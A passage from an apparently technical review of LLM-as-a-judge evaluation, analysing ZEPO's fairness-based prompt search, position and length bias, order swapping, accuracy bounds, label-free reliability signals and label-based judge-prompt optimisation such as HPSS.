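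With too few pairs, the search can select a worse prompt by chance. In the example with 200 pairs, the coin toss might put the better response in slot A 108 times. A flawless judge would then score −0.04 and rank below paraphrase 3, which scored −0.02. The standard error of the share of A is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 pairs and 1 point with 2,400. An evaluator can remove this source of random error by showing every pair in both orders, because a flawless judge then scores exactly 0.

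The variety of source texts matters as well as the number of pairs. The 2,400 SummEval comparisons came from only ten articles, and a prompt wording that balances the verdicts on those ten articles may not balance them on others.

### Results on summaries and dialogues

People had rated each summary separately, but the judge only compares two at a time, so Zhou and colleagues first had to turn its verdicts into a ranking. They used Liu and colleagues' PairS method, which works like the standard sorting algorithm merge sort. It builds short sorted lists, then merges them two at a time by repeatedly comparing the top remaining summary in each. The simplest version needs at most 49 comparisons to rank sixteen summaries, while comparing every pair would take 120. Skipping comparisons relies on the judge's verdicts being transitive, meaning that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers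 X to Z. A fuller version keeps several possible rankings open when the judge's verdicts are uncertain.

The table gives the Spearman correlations between these rankings and human ratings. "Plain" is pairwise judging with the seed instruction. "Pointwise" is the better of the results from plain scoring and G-Eval's weighted average.

| Dataset and aspect | Mistral 7B: plain | ZEPO | Pointwise | Llama-3 8B: plain | ZEPO | Pointwise |
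|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Room, coherence | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| News Room, relevance | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| News Room, informativeness | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| News Room, fluency | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| SummEval, coherence | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| SummEval, fluency | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
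| SummEval, consistency | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| SummEval, relevance | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The paper reports average gains of 17% for Mistral and 10% for Llama. These are differences between correlations multiplied by 100, so a rise from 0.18 to 0.35 appears as 17%. In relative terms, Mistral's average almost doubled and Llama's rose by about 28%.

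Two of the 16 results did not improve. Mistral's correlation for relevance on News Room fell from 0.40 to 0.38, and Llama's correlation for consistency on SummEval stayed at 0.30. A pointwise method still outperformed ZEPO in five cases, four of them on SummEval. For relevance on SummEval, for example, Llama's correlation was 0.46 with pointwise scoring and 0.39 with ZEPO.

ZEPO's advantage over pointwise judging comes entirely from News Room, where it averaged 0.44 with Mistral and 0.56 with Llama, while the pointwise methods averaged about 0.35 with either judge. On SummEval, the averages were nearly the same for ZEPO (0.26 and 0.34) and pointwise judging (0.27 and 0.34). The search there improved a pairwise judge that had been close to useless, but simply asking for scores would have worked as well. Earlier work had already tuned the pointwise prompts, however, which gave them an advantage.

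Later work has also narrowed the gap between direct scoring and pairwise comparison. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) has the judge compare each text with synthetic samples to produce an absolute score, and reports results comparable to pairwise methods on SummEval and TopicalChat.

A stronger judge can matter more than a better prompt. Even after the prompt search, neither small model came close to the Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings that G-Eval had reached on SummEval with GPT-4 in 2023.

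On TopicalChat, where the judge compared replies in a dialogue, the prompt search raised Llama's correlation with human ratings from 0.02 to 0.16 for naturalness, from 0.08 to 0.26 for engagement and from 0.14 to 0.46 for overall quality. Mistral's gains were smaller, at 0.01, 0.07 and 0.06. The paper gives Llama's average before the search as 0.05, but the three starting correlations average 0.08, so the average gain was 0.21, not the reported 0.25.

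These improvements are much larger than those in Subasic and colleagues' study, where the best of five wordings beat the original prompt by at most 0.02. Most of the difference is probably due to the starting points. Subasic and colleagues used mostly larger judges that already worked reasonably well with the original prompt, while ZEPO started with small models that gave very lopsided verdicts under the seed prompts.

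A poor starting prompt also makes it harder to credit the fairness objective with the whole gain. If the seed prompt is unusually bad for a given judge, almost any rewording will help. A baseline that picks one of GPT-3.5's paraphrases at random would show how much choosing the fairest wording adds, but the results table doesn't include one. The table also has no margins of error, and a search that depends on random paraphrases could produce a different result on a second run.

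### The winning prompts

The appendix prints the seed and the winning instruction for five aspects, with their fairness scores. Converted into the share of verdicts that went to the favoured letter, the scores are:

| Aspect | Seed | Winning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 91.7% | 51.8% |
| Relevance | 86.3% | 50.0% |
| Consistency | 79.5% | 51.2% |
| Coherence | 78.8% | 50.7% |
| Informativeness | 71.7% | 50.1% |

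The seed prompts were ordinary, carefully written instructions, and the wording of the fluency prompt gave no sign that it would produce biased judgments. It asked which summary was more fluent and told the judge to return A or B, but the judge gave the same letter more than 90% of the time.

Most of the winning prompts are shorter than the seed prompts, and some change the criterion. The seed prompt for relevance tells the judge to mark a summary down for leaving out key facts or adding irrelevant material. The winning prompt drops both points and asks for the summary that "closely matches the main points of the article using similar language". The seed prompt for consistency defines an inconsistent summary as one that introduces errors, contradictions or distortions of the article. The winning prompt tells the judge to note "any mistakes or differences in the summaries", although two summaries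 can differ without either being wrong.

ZEPO doesn't check whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. The only restriction on GPT-3.5 was not to change the name of the aspect. Because each round starts from the previous winner, small changes in meaning can add up over five rounds. Weng and colleagues had three people approve every rewording of a safety policy. Someone using ZEPO should at least compare the winning prompt with the seed before adopting it. A program could also discard paraphrases that lose a criterion before the judge runs them.

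Some of the gain may come from these changes in meaning. A small model could well perform better with one short question than with a paragraph of conditions. The judge would then have improved because its task became simpler, and the balanced verdicts would be a side effect.

### Other signals that need no labels

Balance is only one of the things an evaluator can measure without human labels. Zhou and colleagues compared four such objectives by checking how well each one predicted a paraphrase's human agreement:

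- *Fairness* is the distance of the verdict shares from an even split.
- *Calibration* uses the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. It averages $\log p_A - \log p_B$ over all pairs, and the score is highest when that average is zero.
- *Confidence* is highest when the judge puts nearly all its probability on one letter in each comparison.
- *Context-free confidence* is the same quantity measured with "N/A" in place of real texts, as in contextual calibration.

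Fairness had the strongest rank correlation with human agreement, followed by calibration. The two confidence measures predicted it poorly, because a judge can be confident whether or not its verdicts are useful. For example, a judge that answers A with 99% probability on every pair is very confident, but its verdicts contain no information about which response is better.

Calibration and fairness can indicate opposite biases. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.99 on 40 pairs and 0.40 on the other 60. It picks A 40 times out of 100, a mild lean towards B with a fairness score of −0.10. But the average of $\log p_A - \log p_B$ is about +1.6, which indicates a strong lean towards A, because the 40 extreme probabilities outweigh the 60 moderate ones. Picking winners uses only the verdicts, so it makes sense that fairness, which counts verdicts, predicted human agreement better than calibration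 did.

All four objectives are measured on the judge's output as a whole, but an evaluator can also look for contradictions between individual verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures two kinds without labels, namely unstable preferences within a pair and sets of verdicts that cannot form a consistent ranking. When judges wrote their own rubric first, the measure for single pairs fell by 16.1% and the measure for whole rankings by 11.0%. Either measure could replace fairness in step 4 of the search, although a low rate of contradictions, like an even split, does not prove that the judge is accurate.

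### Combining the search with order swapping

Zhou and colleagues also tested ZEPO together with order swapping, averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders. These are Llama-3 8B's correlations with human ratings on News Room:

| Aspect | Plain | ZEPO | Swapping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Relevance | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Informativeness | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
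| Fluency | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Swapping alone did better than the search alone on every aspect. It also doesn't need a second model, unlabelled pairs or a check for changes in meaning, so it makes sense to do it first. Adding the search to swapping raised the average by another 0.03 because coherence and informativeness improved. Relevance did not change, and fluency fell by 0.01.

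Using the search alone makes more sense when a team has too many pairs to afford a second call for each. On News Room, the search gained 0.08, compared with 0.13 from swapping, and did not add to the cost of later verdicts.

The judge was still sensitive to wording after swapping. On SummEval coherence, Llama-3's correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 across equivalent instructions. A swapped verdict does not favour either slot, so bias towards one letter cannot fully explain this range, and the simple model described earlier, in which rewording changes only that bias, is incomplete. The wording probably also affects how the judge weighs the texts themselves.

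Zhou and colleagues report that balance still predicted human agreement after swapping, again along a roughly quadratic curve. This is puzzling because a fully swapped judge picks the same response whichever letter it carries. If a coin toss decides the letters, the judge should choose A about half the time under every wording, and any remaining imbalance should be due to chance. Perhaps texts were not assigned to slots fully at random in this test. In a sorting method like PairS, for instance, the state of the two lists determines which text goes where.

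Whatever the explanation, anyone using both methods should run the search on verdicts from a single order and turn on swapping afterwards, because swapping during the search leaves the fairness score with almost nothing to measure.

An evaluator without human labels can average the judge's scores over several prompt wordings to address the variation that remains after swapping, as Subasic and colleagues did. Identifying the wording that scores 0.43 instead of 0.26 requires human labels, which a later section covers.

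### Evidence from newer judges

Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B are small models from 2023 and 2024, and no published study appears to have repeated the ZEPO experiment on the much stronger judges now available. How much a current judge would gain is therefore unknown, but there is some evidence on whether its verdicts are lopsided enough to leave room for improvement.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested four judges on summaries of 200 recent science articles from the *Guardian*. They kept the summaries close to equal length and showed each of 1,200 pairs in both orders. They also tried two layouts of the prompt, with the article before the summaries or after them. The shares below follow from their counts of pairs on which the judge chose the same slot twice:

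| Judge | Article first: share of first slot | Reversal rate | Summaries first: share of first slot | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75.6% | 53% | 40.8% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 28% | 37.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51.9% | 27% | 34.1% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 56.7% | 25% | 49.5% | 24% |

Using a larger model does not by itself solve the problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, more than 80 times as many as Llama-3 8B, yet its verdicts could be as lopsided as those under some of ZEPO's seeds. However, the near-equal summaries made this a hard test, since position affects a judge's verdict most when the judge can't distinguish the two texts.

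Moving the article changed the balance by a surprising amount. In seven of the eight cases the judge favoured the summary next to the article, and the exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first. ZEPO rewords the instruction but not the layout, so it would never find this effect. A search could easily include the layout. *HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) does vary the order of the prompt's parts, but it scores each version against human ratings.

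Using the fairness objective to choose a layout for each judge would have selected the one with fewer reversals in all four cases. This is mildly encouraging, but part of it is automatic, because a judge can only favour one slot overall by reversing on some pairs. A judge can also choose the two slots about equally and still reverse often. With the article first, GPT-5-mini chose the first slot 51.9% of the time, a fairness score of −0.019, but reversed its verdict on 27% of pairs. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show whether the fairer layout was also more accurate.

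Small edits to the instruction also changed these judges' verdicts. When Zarei and colleagues let the judge answer "Equal", DeepSeek used the option on only one pair with the article first, yet its share of first-slot verdicts rose from 75.6% to 84.5%. Where a judge named a winner under both prompts, the winner changed in 10% to 24% of cases, depending on the judge and layout. Some of these changes are noise, since two of the judges do not give fully repeatable answers even at temperature zero.

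The later method closest to ZEPO relies on verdict reversals instead of balance. In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare answers to questions about images. The judge first compares each pair in both orders using a plain prompt. The verdict stands if the same response wins both times. If the verdict reverses, the judge writes a new instruction for that pair, judges it again and criticises its own decision. It adds the lessons to a set of notes, which it uses to write instructions for later pairs.

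The share of pairs for which the judge picked the same winner in both orders rose from 80% to 94% on one benchmark and from 86% to 95% on another. The share it got right in both orders rose from 53% to 65% and from 75% to 81%. Of the pairs whose winner stopped changing with the order, roughly 86% on the first benchmark and 73% on the second went to the right response, so the judge was not just settling on one answer arbitrarily.

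The method processed 3.9 times as much text as a single plain verdict per pair, and the two initial passes accounted for about half of that. Jwa and colleagues did not include ZEPO among their baselines, so there is no direct comparison. Because reversals identify specific pairs, their method can focus computation on those where the judge is inconsistent. It would also detect an erratic judge whose reversals cancel out in the overall split.

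Jwa and colleagues' method also requires a more capable judge than ZEPO, which leaves the rewriting to a separate model and so can benefit even a 7-billion-parameter judge. When they tried their method on Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, the model often failed to write a usable instruction. In their method, the judge also never revisits a pair on which it picked the wrong response in both orders.

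## Checking whether balanced verdicts mean accurate verdicts

ZEPO keeps whichever wording splits the verdicts most evenly, on the assumption that this wording is also the most accurate. A lopsided split limits how accurate a judge can be, but a judge with an even split can still have any level of accuracy.

### How a lean limits accuracy

Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which response A is truly better, and $p$ the share in which the judge picks A. Suppose the judge wrongly picks A on a share $a$ of all pairs and wrongly picks B on a share $b$. Each wrong A adds an A verdict and each wrong B removes one, so $p = q + a - b$. The error rate is $a + b$, which cannot be smaller than the gap between $a$ and $b$:

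$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (a + b) \le 1 - |a - b| = 1 - |p - q|$$

When the order is random, $q$ is about 0.5, so a judge that picks A 75% of the time can be right on at most 75% of pairs. It reaches that figure only if it never wrongly picks B.

In two-way judging, the maximum possible accuracy is 1 plus the fairness score. Under ZEPO's seed prompt for fluency, the judge chose the same letter 91.7% of the time, so it could not have been right on more than about 58% of randomly ordered pairs. Calculating this limit requires no human labels. The winning prompt raised the maximum to about 98%, but the judge's actual accuracy could still have been much lower.

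A similar argument shows that the error rate is at least $|p - 0.5|$ when the order is random. A judge that always answers A is right on exactly half the pairs, while a judge that splits its verdicts evenly can be right on none of them, all of them, or any share in between.

### Three judges with the same balance

Here are three invented judges that each pick A half the time when the order is random. In this example, the longer response is better in 60% of pairs.

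| Judge | Share of A | Accuracy | Same winner after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer response | 50% | 60% | 100% |

The fairness objective gives all three judges the same score, apart from sampling error. A swap test detects the judge that flips a coin, but not the one that picks the longer response.

Zhou and colleagues list a preference for longer answers among the causes of lopsided verdicts. But showing the answers in random order cancels the effect of this preference on how verdicts split between positions, as it does for a preference for markdown or for the judge's own writing style. The fairness objective therefore detects only a preference for a letter or a position.

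ZEPO's search could therefore make a length bias worse. If one paraphrase gives sensible verdicts split 53/47, and another gives an even split by always choosing the longer text, ZEPO selects the second.

### When the order is not random

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one and always puts the new model's answer in slot A. If the new answer is better in 80% of pairs, a perfect judge picks A 80% of the time and gets a fairness score of −0.30. A coin flip gets about 0, so a search that maximises fairness would rank it above the perfect judge. Any judge that splits its verdicts evenly on this set is right on at most 70% of pairs, since $1 - |0.5 - 0.8| = 0.7$.

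RewardBench, a set of paired responses with known winners, lists the better response first in every pair. A perfect judge shown the pairs in that order would always choose the first response and score −0.5, the lowest possible fairness score. Norman and colleagues randomised the order separately for each pair before running their 21 judges on the set.

The remedy is to randomise the order of the responses in each pair, or to show every pair in both orders and count the verdicts from both. An evaluator who knew the true share could use it as the target instead of one half, but estimating it requires human labels, which could be used to test the prompts directly.

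### Ties and more than two options

Randomising the order of the answers does not determine how often a tie is the correct verdict. On Soumik's MT-Bench sample, where people called 24% of comparisons ties, a perfect judge would choose A 38% of the time, B 38% and a tie 24%. With three options, ZEPO's formula measures how far the verdicts are from an even split, so it scores this judge −0.06 and a judge that gives each verdict exactly a third of the time 0.

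The accuracy bound extends to any number of options:

$$\text{accuracy} \le \sum_j \min(p_j, q_j)$$

A judge can't correctly choose option $j$ more often than it chooses $j$, or more often than $j$ is correct. A judge with a perfect fairness score would choose each of the three options exactly a third of the time. On this sample, where one option is correct in only 24% of comparisons, that judge could be right on at most 1/3 + 1/3 + 0.24, or about 91%, of comparisons.

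When ties are allowed, a better objective is $-|p_A - p_B|$, which compares only the shares of A and B verdicts. It needs a separate check on the number of ties, because a judge that calls every pair a tie would also score 0, the maximum.

The original formula applies unchanged when a judge picks the best of four responses in random order, because each position should win a quarter of the time. Zhou and colleagues expect their objective to extend to more options in this way, but they tested it only on pairs. Ratings from 1 to 5 have no uniform target, for the same reason that batch calibration does not suit them.

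### Sampling error

The share of A verdicts is an estimate, and its standard error over $n$ randomly ordered pairs is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 pairs and an even split, the standard error is 0.035. Shares of 0.48 and 0.51 are both within one standard error of 0.5, so neither prompt has a detectable lean.

Running both prompts on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, but usually not precise enough. The two shares correspond to 96 and 102 A verdicts. If the wordings give different verdicts on 40 of the 200 pairs, the difference between the two counts has a standard error of about √40, or six verdicts. Separating these shares by two standard errors would take about 900 pairs.

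Choosing among many candidates adds another error, because the winning prompt may have won by chance. Suppose 25 paraphrases would all pick A 55% of the time in the long run, and the evaluator tests each on its own 200 pairs. There is about an 80% chance that at least one of them produces between 99 and 101 A verdicts. The evaluator would then report that prompt as balanced, even though it favours A by five points. Using the same pairs for every paraphrase reduces this effect because their chance errors are then partly correlated. Testing the winner again on fresh pairs gives an unbiased estimate of how often it picks A.

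Zhou and colleagues say ZEPO needs enough unlabelled pairs but consider this a mild requirement. Even their smallest sample, on News Room, gives a standard error of only 1.7 points, if the comparisons are independent.

An evaluator with a fixed budget can measure the balance between first- and second-position verdicts more precisely by judging fewer pairs, each in both orders. Only pairs whose verdict reverses when the order is swapped can then make the split uneven, so the standard error is about $\sqrt{r/n}/2$, where $r$ is the reversal rate and $n$ is the number of pairs. With 200 calls and a reversal rate of 20%, judging 100 pairs in both orders gives a standard error of 0.022, compared with 0.035 for judging 200 pairs once each.

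Very small differences in balance are also hardly worth pursuing. Moving from a 52/48 split to 51/49 raises the maximum possible accuracy from 98% to 99%. Among prompts with nearly even splits, the better choice is the one closest in meaning to the original instruction.

### When balance can rank prompts

A defender of ZEPO can reply that the search only compares paraphrases of one sensible instruction, all given to the same model, so it never has to tell a perfect judge from one that picks at random. If the wording mostly changes the judge's preference bias and hardly affects its ability to recognise the better text, the most balanced paraphrase will also be the most accurate.

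Signal detection theory makes this argument precise. It separates a judge's sensitivity, which is its ability to tell two cases apart, from its criterion, which is the amount of evidence it needs before giving one answer instead of the other. Suppose a judge forms a noisy impression of each pair, with an average of $+\mu$ when A is better and $-\mu$ when B is better, and a standard deviation of 1. It picks A when the impression exceeds a cut-off $c$. If each response is better half the time, then:

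$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi(\mu - c) + \Phi(\mu + c)\big]$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. Four invented prompts give these results:

| Prompt | Sensitivity $\mu$ | Cut-off $c$ | Share of A | Accuracy | Accuracy with no lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 50% | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 38% | 81% | 84% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 26% | 74% | 84% |
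| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 50% | 79% | 79% |

Prompts 1 to 3 differ only in their lean, and balance ranks them correctly, but order swapping would make all three equally good. Prompt 4 has lower sensitivity, yet the fairness objective scores it above the more accurate prompt 2. The reply therefore works best for someone who cannot afford a second call per pair and whose candidates are very similar.

There is some evidence that changing a judge's prompt can shift its verdicts with little effect on their accuracy. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), removing the list of valid scores from the prompt changed about 30% of scores by one point, but agreement with people stayed largely the same. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models on marking 600 answers as correct or incorrect against a reference answer. It varied the amount of detail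 in the prompt and the models' reasoning effort, which gave 60 combinations. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and rarely depended on either setting. Leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepts a wrong answer, fell by 28.9 percentage points with the most detailed prompts.

That drop reflects only a few verdicts, because an accuracy of 96.5% leaves 21 mistakes in 600 answers. About six of them would have changed from wrongly accepting to wrongly rejecting, which moves the overall share of "correct" verdicts by 2 points. The accuracy bound also means that a judge that is wrong on 3.5% of items can lean by at most 3.5 points, so the fairness objective would have almost nothing to improve on a task this easy for current models. The accuracy figures also depend partly on the judges themselves, because the researchers took the majority verdict as the correct label wherever at least 90%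 of the designs agreed, which covered 553 of the 600 items.

Prompts made more difference when the same models rated how toxic a sentence was, which is a subjective task. More detailed prompts with examples raised the models' agreement with people from 0.910 to 0.941 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Agreement on sentiment stayed at about 0.964.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a clearer example of a model that strongly favours one verdict but can still distinguish the two kinds of text. Four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI, using five versions of the prompt. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI under any version, an extreme lean towards "human". Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked a random AI message above a random human one between 69% and 90% of the time, where guessing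 would give 50%. That range appears to reflect the different prompts, in which case their wording also had a considerable effect on how well the model distinguished the messages. However, these were judgements of authorship, and a model may behave differently when it compares the quality of two texts.

Across models, balance is an unreliable guide to accuracy. The rank correlation between a small lean and high agreement with people (kappa) is only 0.15, calculated from the figures that Norman and colleagues report for their 21 judges on MT-Bench. GPT-5.4 mini leaned by just 1.3 points but had the lowest kappa, while DeepSeek V3.2 leaned by 9.4 points and had the third highest. A small lean on MT-Bench correlates more strongly, at 0.61, with kappa on the harder JudgeBench, probably because stronger models tend to do well on both measures. A defender of balance as a guide would not expect it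 to rank different models anyway, because ability differs far more between models than within one model under several paraphrases.

Seventeen of the 21 judges leaned by less than 6 points. Changing just enough of their verdicts to produce an even split could therefore have raised their accuracy by at most 6 points, and by less in practice, because some of those verdicts would have been right before the change.

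An experiment on a current judge could settle the matter. It would need perhaps 30 paraphrases of one instruction, all checked to confirm that they mean the same thing, and over 1,000 randomly ordered pairs with human labels that the search never uses. The evaluator would measure each paraphrase's balance, its accuracy in a single order, and its accuracy after swapping. The defenders would be right if the most balanced paraphrase clearly beat a randomly chosen one on new pairs. If that advantage disappeared after swapping, the search would only be a substitute for swapping that takes less compute. If large differences in accuracy remained after swapping and were unrelated to balance, that would show that the wording affects the judge's ability in ways the fairness objective doesn't measure.

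### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

An evaluator could instead choose the wording whose verdicts agree most with those of the other wordings, or the one whose verdicts reverse least often when the two responses swap positions. Either method would rule out the coin flip but not the judge that always picks the longer response, because that judge is completely consistent.

The more consistent judge can even be the less accurate one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each. Llama-3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with human scores, compared with 0.340 for Qwen. The nine annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so noisy human ratings don't explain the models'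 low correlations. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the exact numbers may be different in ordinary use.

Agreement between wordings may not be good evidence of accuracy, because all the wordings run on the same model and are likely to share its mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, the majority of five wordings that are each right 80% of the time would be right 94% of the time, and a wording that often disagreed with the majority would probably be a bad one. Different models also share mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges marked the 92 items that another judge had got wrong on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. They repeated its wrong answer in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected from independent mistakes.

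Recent label-free research has mostly combined judges or flagged doubtful verdicts. Little work since ZEPO has addressed choosing a judge prompt without labels, apart from Jwa and colleagues' method, which rewrites the instruction when a verdict reverses. An evaluator could adapt the approach that Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. They estimate the quality of the compared models and the reliability of each judge together, from the verdicts alone, and give more weight to judges whose verdicts closely follow the estimated quality differences. Treating each prompt wording as a separate judge would produce a reliability estimate for every prompt, but if most wordings favour long answers, the estimated quality will partly measure length. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via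 Ising Models* (2026) addresses part of this problem by modelling the dependence that arises when judges share a prompt or a weakness.

The closest work on individual verdicts is SCUR, a label-free risk score by Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*. A panel of judges compares each pair, in some datasets also with the order swapped or the rubric changed. SCUR then measures how divided the panel is, how far each judge's confidence departs from what the other judges' answers predict, and how much the changes in order or rubric affect the verdict. It converts each measure into a percentile $z$ and combines them:

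$$\text{risk} = 1 - \big[(1 - z_1)(1 - z_2)(1 - z_3)\big]^{1/3}$$

A pair at the 90th percentile on one measure and the 50th on the other two gets a risk of 0.71. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, the majority of up to 17 judges was wrong on 34.3% of all pairs and on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk. When the best of four simpler scores selected the half, the error rate was 22.2%.

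SCUR ranks pairs, so it can help an evaluator decide which to send to a person, but it does not choose a prompt. Ba and colleagues warn that judges can "agree for the same wrong reason". Their measures all start from the panel's own answers, so the risk score can be low even when every judge shares a bias.

### Letting an LLM choose between prompts

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes another label-free method, PDO, for improving task prompts, the instructions that tell a model how to answer questions. PDO compares two candidate prompts by running both on the same inputs and having an LLM judge pick the better answer each time.

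Comparing every pair of prompts would take a lot of computation, so PDO concentrates on informative duels. For each pair, it keeps a probability distribution over how often one prompt beats the other, based on the duels so far. After seven wins and three losses, the distribution averages 0.67 but still allows for a much higher or lower true rate. PDO draws a random value from each distribution, picks the prompt that wins most of these simulated contests, and matches it with an opponent that might still beat it. Prompts with few duels have wide distributions, so they can still be picked. From time to time, PDO replaces the weakest prompts with variations on the best ones. At the end, it selects the prompt that beats the most others.

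PDO had the highest accuracy of the label-free methods on 13 of 16 difficult reasoning tasks. Its success depended heavily on the judge. On questions about geometric shapes where two prompts led to different answers, Llama 3.3 70B picked the right answer only 59% of the time. The prompt that PDO selected reached 59.8% accuracy on this task, while the prompt selected from the same candidates using labels reached 71.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the right answer 87% of the time, and using it as the judge led to better prompts.

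*UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also optimises task prompts, but it searches a tree in which each new prompt revises its parent. The judge compares the two prompts' answers in both orders, scoring each comparison from 1 to 5, where 5 strongly favours the answer shown first. If it gives 4 when the new prompt's answer comes first and 3 when it comes second, the new prompt's average score is (4 + (6 − 3))/2 = 3.5, which UPA records as 0.625 of a win. Across five benchmarks, UPA averaged 69.3% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for PDO. When the judge saw the answers in only one order, UPA's average fell to 68.5%, a small difference for results based on three runs.

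Both methods control for position, which PDO does by randomising the order of the answers, but neither removes the judge's other biases. If the judge favours long answers, the search will find prompts that produce them, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that PDO may favour styles the judge prefers. Testing on questions with known answers shows whether the prompt improved. For open-ended writing, Peng and colleagues also used an LLM judge to measure success, so answers that suited a bias shared by both judges would count as an improvement. Wu and colleagues rescored their open-ended answers with four models from other developers, and PDO kept its lead over an earlier method under all four. That lead is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, but it could still come from a preference common to LLMs.

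Using either method on a judge prompt would be circular. A judge prompt produces a verdict, and a second LLM can tell which of two conflicting verdicts is right only by judging the pair of responses itself. The search would then favour wordings that make the first judge agree with the second. That could still be useful for making a cheap judge match an expensive one, provided the expensive judge has already done well against human labels.

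## Optimising the prompt against human labels

When people have already compared or scored a set of outputs, a search can rate each judge prompt by how well the resulting verdicts agree with theirs, instead of relying on a substitute such as how balanced the judge's preferences are. However, human labels cost money, and the search favours prompts that reproduce the annotators' judgments, including their biases.

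### The common loop

Most methods repeat five steps:

1. Propose one or more judge prompts.
2. Run the judge on labelled items under each prompt.
3. Compare its verdicts with the labels.
4. Revise the prompts, using either the scores alone or a written account of the mistakes.
5. Keep the best prompt or prompts and repeat.

ZEPO follows the same loop but measures balance in step 3.

The evaluator first decides whether the search may change only the prompt's wording or also its criteria, scale, worked examples and the order of its parts. A larger search space is more likely to contain a much better prompt, but also more likely to contain a prompt that fits the labelled items by chance.

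The measure used in step 3 affects which faults the search corrects. Rank correlation is the same whether or not a judge marks every summary two points too low, so a search that maximises it won't favour prompts that fix this. Mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between judge and human scores, penalises the low marks. But a search can reduce this error just by shifting the judge's scale, without making the judge better at telling good summaries from bad ones.

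The evaluator should split the labels into three sets: a training set on which the optimiser can study the judge's mistakes, a validation set for choosing between prompts, and a test set used once at the end. The test set is necessary because luck usually inflates the winning prompt's validation score. Suppose 71 prompts each have a true accuracy of 70%, and the evaluator tests each on a separate sample of 100 items. The best score will typically be about 81%. Related items should also stay in the same set. SummEval has sixteen summaries of each article, so randomly splitting the summaries would test the prompt on articles that the optimiser has already seen.

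Published methods use anywhere from 20 labels to nearly 10,000, depending mainly on how much they change.

### Searching over the parts of a prompt

Heuristic Prompting Strategy Search (HPSS), the method by Wen and colleagues that varies the order of a prompt's parts, chooses among fixed options for eight factors:

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Scale | 1–3, 1–5, 1–10, 1–50 or 1–100 |
| Human-scored examples | 0, 3, 5 or 10 |
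| Criteria | None, written by people, or written by the judge |
| Reference answer | None, written by the judge beforehand, or written while rating |
| Explanation | None, before the score, or after it |
| Evaluation steps | None, or written by the judge |
| Questions about the specific item | None, or written by the judge |
| Order of task, rules and texts | Six possible orders |

The options for the eight factors make 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 12,960 combinations, and HPSS tries only 71. The first 21 are the MT-Bench scoring prompt and the twenty prompts that differ from it in one factor. HPSS uses their results to give each option an initial advantage, which is its correlation with human scores minus the average for that factor.

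HPSS then keeps the five best prompts and changes each twice per round. Usually it changes one factor, favouring options with a high advantage and adding a bonus for options it has rarely tried. About one time in five, it switches to the untested combination whose options have the highest total advantage.

After each single-factor change, HPSS updates the advantage of the new option. It subtracts the replaced option's advantage from the old prompt's correlation to estimate how an average option would have done. It then subtracts that estimate from the new prompt's correlation to measure the new option's advantage, and averages the result with earlier measurements. Finally, it shifts all the advantages for that factor so that they again average zero.

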